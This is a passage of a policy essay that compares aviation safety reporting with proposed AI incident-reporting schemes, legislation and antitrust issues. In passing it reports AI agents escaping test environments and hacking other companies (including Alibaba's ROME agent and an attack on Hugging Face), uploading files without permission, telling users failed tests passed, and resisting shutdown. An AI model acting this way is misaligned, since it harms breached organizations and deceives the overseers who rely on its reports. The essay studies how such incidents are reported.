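Unauthorized intrusions are more like crashes, because other developers can suffer for them. In November 2026 three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (unrelated to the proposed SAFE exchange), which would set federal safety rules for frontier AI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs justifying the rules by saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies'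 systems". The rules would also bind developers whose models had never done so. A rival might face new regulation and still win customers from the company responsible, much as shareholders in the major airlines gained from ValuJet's troubles.

Companies' disclosures so far roughly fit this division. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of agents that broke into other organizations or uploaded files without permission. The Forum's agreement doesn't cover how often an agent gets ordinary work wrong. The Forum says the first year of sharing helped it develop resources for dealing with misuse, meaning harm by people who use the models. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how members were using the agreement.

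Developers publish some reliability figures, such as the error rates of Anthropic's auto mode. But they choose which figures to release and when, and favorable ones also serve as advertising. There is no public evidence that any developer gives its rivals a full record of its agents' failures.

Even developers' disclosures of intrusions are weaker evidence of willingness to share than they seem. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies that agents had breached, as well as from the developers. Once a victim has announced an attack, the developer has already suffered much of the harm from exposure and loses little by explaining what happened.

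A case that nobody outside the company noticed would be a better test. One may be the escape of Alibaba's agent ROME, which a reader, Justin Philip Flores, described in a comment on a CircleID article. A firewall caught the escape, and the team training the agent first assumed it was an ordinary security breach. They traced the activity to their own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps with their training records. Alibaba published this, but as an anecdote in a much larger research paper, and Flores says the press didn't pick it up for months.

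The two kinds of data also overlap. An agent that tells its user a failed test has passed is misbehaving and is also a worse product. The Forum lets members use what they learn to create training data that corrects known safety gaps. A rival that trained its agent not to hide failed tests would make the agent safer and probably increase sales. Restrictions on use can't fully separate these benefits, so a leading developer would give up the least by sharing reports of intrusions first.

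### Which of aviation's conditions exist for AI

| Condition in aviation | AI in late 2026 | What could be built |
|---|---|---|
| a regulator that waives some penalties | reporting duties in some places, no general waiver | legal protection for early reports |
| unions that protect people who report | no union role in the existing channels | protection for whistleblowers |
| a trusted holder of the data | an industry forum and a draft exchange | a hub at a non-enforcing agency |
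| an independent investigator | voluntary, limited investigations | compulsory investigations of serious cases |
| shared suppliers | shared cloud services and software, separate models | suppliers as members of the pool |

Pilots report to NASA partly because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licenses. AI developers in the United States face fewer specific penalties, so a waiver of penalties is worth less to them. The SAFE AI Act's civil penalties would make a waiver worth more. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes both shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part and punishing deliberate or negligent misreporting.

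Flores doubts that lawmakers or voters would give AI companies immunity after the summer's disclosures. That is a strong objection to excusing a breach like the one at Hugging Face. But the FAA's waiver doesn't cover accidents or deliberate violations, and Congress could offer AI developers an equally narrow waiver that covers promptly reported near misses and leaves victims free to sue over actual damage.

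The role of pilots' unions is harder to replace. An engineer who reports an agent's misbehavior usually isn't admitting a mistake of her own, and the agent has no license that could be revoked. But she may have set up the test badly, and her report may embarrass her employer. Croxton and colleagues propose forbidding employers from preventing such disclosures or retaliating for them, following SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Such a law would help an employee who was already in conflict with her company. A pilots' union does more, because it negotiates the terms of the reporting program beforehand and has a seat on the committee that reads the reports.

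Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who worked on technology and development at the United Nations, thinks the main gap in SAFE is the lack of a trusted public body to hold the data. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he recalls flying through the corner of restricted airspace near an airport. He thought he had permission to enter because another radio call had blocked part of the controller's message. He reported the mistake to NASA because it was public, had no power to punish him and had no commercial interest in the outcome. SAFE would depend on its own members instead.

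Croxton and colleagues would give the job to NIST, at a cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. NIST doesn't enforce rules, and it already analyzes reports of software flaws. But they also suggest that its staff might pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to limit retribution against companies that reported them voluntarily. That would alarm a company's lawyer, so an AI hub would need a limit as clear as the one at NASA, which passes on names only for crimes and accidents.

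MITRE is another plausible candidate. It holds the airlines' data and also runs the government-funded laboratory that maintains the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. It therefore has experience with both competitors' confidential records and public technical warnings.

No one investigates AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates accidents. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious cases. It also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have helped after the attack on Hugging Face. A new House caucus plans to use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to assess the causes of AI incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help Congress respond quickly, but politicians who are also writing AI laws can't replace investigators.

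Developers may fear that an investigator with the power to demand their logs would increase their legal risk, and it probably would in the cases investigated. In aviation, however, the NTSB's investigations haven't stopped pilots from voluntarily reporting lesser events.

AI developers only partly meet the remaining condition, shared suppliers. Two airlines that fly the 737 have the same rudder design, but rival developers train separate models, so a fault in one model may not exist in another. Developers have more in common in the services around their models. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident can be spread among a developer's partners, cloud providers and the companies that build on its models, and that nobody sees all of them. This makes the case for SAFE stronger than its membership list suggests. The alliance lacks most of the frontier developers, but it includes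 suppliers and operators who may see an agent's intrusion before the developer does.

### Who must report, and who may read the reports

SAFE's backers want companies to share incidents without waiting for a law. Accascina supports the project but asks whether it would protect the company that failed, its users, or the researchers trying to understand the weakness. He proposes keeping individual reports confidential and making the lessons public. Any exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time, and the company concerned wouldn't decide alone whether publication was safe.

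He also wants countries outside the leading AI markets to take part from the start. As a warning, he cites the internet's naming system, which the United States began moving to private management in 1998 but whose oversight wasn't settled until 2016. He argues that by the end of a pilot phase, the founding members will have fixed the categories and gathered most of the evidence. This is persuasive for the categories, which are hard to change later without breaking trends in the data. It is less clear that a small exchange needs worldwide membership before it receives any reports.

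Public lessons also make joining less attractive, because outsiders can read them without contributing. Croxton and colleagues' incentive makes joining more attractive by giving contributors more than everyone else. Aviation uses both approaches. Anyone can search NASA's database, but only ASIAS members can compare their own rates with the rest of the industry's. An AI pool could similarly publish warnings and share comparisons only with its members.

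Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, would make reporting compulsory only for severe, narrowly defined events and voluntary for lesser ones. They argue that a broad or vague duty could produce superficial compliance or overwhelm the authorities with poor reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar proposal, which would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and biological, chemical or nuclear threats, but leave the reporting of near misses voluntary. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* adds a way for journalists, watchdogs and the public to report incidents.

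*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends a reporting system for harmful events, along with protection for whistleblowers and for outsiders who test models. California's governor asked for the report, which endorses no particular bill and describes its approach as "trust but verify". It isn't fully independent support for the academic proposal, since Gailmard and Spence belonged to its writing group.

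Both works focus on harm that occurs after a developer releases a model. That was reasonable in 2025, but the attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was still testing. GovAI's proposals cover training, testing and internal use, so they fit the events of 2026 better.

GovAI also differs from Gailmard and colleagues in wanting developers to be legally required to report near misses. The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone could catch a company that didn't report one. Flores points out that controllers and military radar can detect an aircraft without its pilot reporting anything, whereas an AI oversight body depends on what developers tell it. A legal requirement would therefore add little when only the developer knew about a near miss, unless auditors could search its logs. IAPS suggests that approved auditors could help detect misreporting. Until auditors can search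 those logs, protected voluntary reports are likely to reveal more near misses than a law would. Accascina made a more modest claim in reply to Flores, that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

Victims of intrusions by AI agents could provide some of the independent detection that radar provides in aviation. A federal rule under White House review since October would require many companies in critical industries, including information technology, to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. According to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule will probably take effect in early 2027. If an agent broke into one of these companies, the company would probably have to report the breach even if the agent's developer said nothing, though it might not know whose agent it was.

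Several members of Congress prefer compulsory reporting by developers:

- Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most capable models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, such as a model resisting shutdown. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.
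- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require incident reports and review by independent organizations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would also replace state laws on frontier safety. One of its authors, Lori Trahan, has since been reworking it to replace only weaker state laws and to require more incident reporting.
- The SAFE AI Act would combine incident reporting with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and leave states free to go further.

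Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Lau and colleagues also report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory reporting, liability rules and government power to halt the riskiest models.

The case for a duty to report is that a company shouldn't decide alone whether the public learns about its failures. As Jacobs put it, "No industry gets to police itself". But compulsory reports needn't be public, and Moran's bill would protect sensitive information. Rival developers would also learn nothing from a report to the Commerce Department unless somebody turned it into a warning they could use, as NASA does with pilots' reports. Full publication would reach rivals directly, but it would also give a developer a strong reason to write as little as the law allowed.

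### Antitrust and the cybersecurity law

US antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up customers, and even exchanging information can be illegal if it harms competition. The risk is greater when there are few competitors, because each can more easily work out what the others will do. If six developers shared failure rates for their unreleased models, each could estimate when its rivals would be ready to launch, and might delay its own product or charge more. A description of a past break-in reveals much less about a developer's launch plans.

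Agreeing on what to do may be legally riskier than sharing data. CAST's members choose safety measures together. If AI developers agreed that none of them would release a certain kind of agent until it passed a test, a court might treat that as a safety measure or as an agreement to restrict competition. The Forum's agreement doesn't raise this question because it covers only information.

In a 2014 joint statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies also used to tell health care providers how to exchange prices and costs safely through surveys. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five providers had to contribute, with none accounting for more than 25 percent of any statistic. The agencies withdrew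 the health care guidance in 2023 and their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024.

Those conditions are still a sensible starting point for an AI pool, but the last would be hard to meet because, with only six members, a leading developer could easily account for more than a quarter of the total.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection for some of the data. It shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the act also protects confidential business information given to the government and overrides conflicting state laws. It doesn't protect the conduct that a company describes, so if a developer's agent had broken into a hospital's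 network, the hospital could still sue.

The act would probably cover technical signs of an agent's attack, such as the addresses it used and the flaw it exploited. It is much less likely to cover an agent that hid a mistake from its user. Michael Daniel, who heads a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them, for example to include distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model.

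The act's future is uncertain. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, with two brief lapses. The current extension ends on December 11, 2026. Bills in both chambers would renew it through 2035, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to restrict government pressure on social media companies. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to renew the act in the annual defense bill.

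The lapses are a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Daniel said he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the first lapse seemed to have had limited effect. Companies that already trusted one another apparently kept sharing, much as airlines did after a court refused to protect Comair's reports. But the lapses were short, and companies could hope for a retroactive renewal, which Congress granted in February 2026.

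Daniel also thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. That matters more for AI, because most sharing has yet to begin. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) say the Treasury's new clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, Gold Eagle, depends on the act's protections.

### Details that could help attackers

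A report explaining how an agent escaped from its test environment may help a criminal do the same with another agent, whereas a report about a confusing approach chart is of little use to someone who wants to cause a crash. The Forum's members already share jailbreaks (instructions that get a model to ignore its safeguards), which carry the same risk. A pool of such reports would also attract hackers.

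The risk of a leak grows with the number of members. If each member has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking a sensitive report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among the Forum's six members is about 6 percent a year. Among 120 organizations, roughly the number in the alliance behind SAFE when it published its draft, the chance is about 70 percent.

The pool could therefore send the full method at first only to those who can fix the flaw, and warn other members what to check. For example, it could tell them that an agent had reached the internet through a software installation service, but leave out the commands the agent used. It could share the details once the affected companies had fixed the flaw.

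Companies could use security as an excuse to delay embarrassing news, so Accascina wants a time limit on exceptions and someone other than the company to review them. But a fixed date can force publication before everyone has installed the fix. Whoever holds the data would have to decide such cases, and would need enough technical skill to judge whether a detail is dangerous or just embarrassing.
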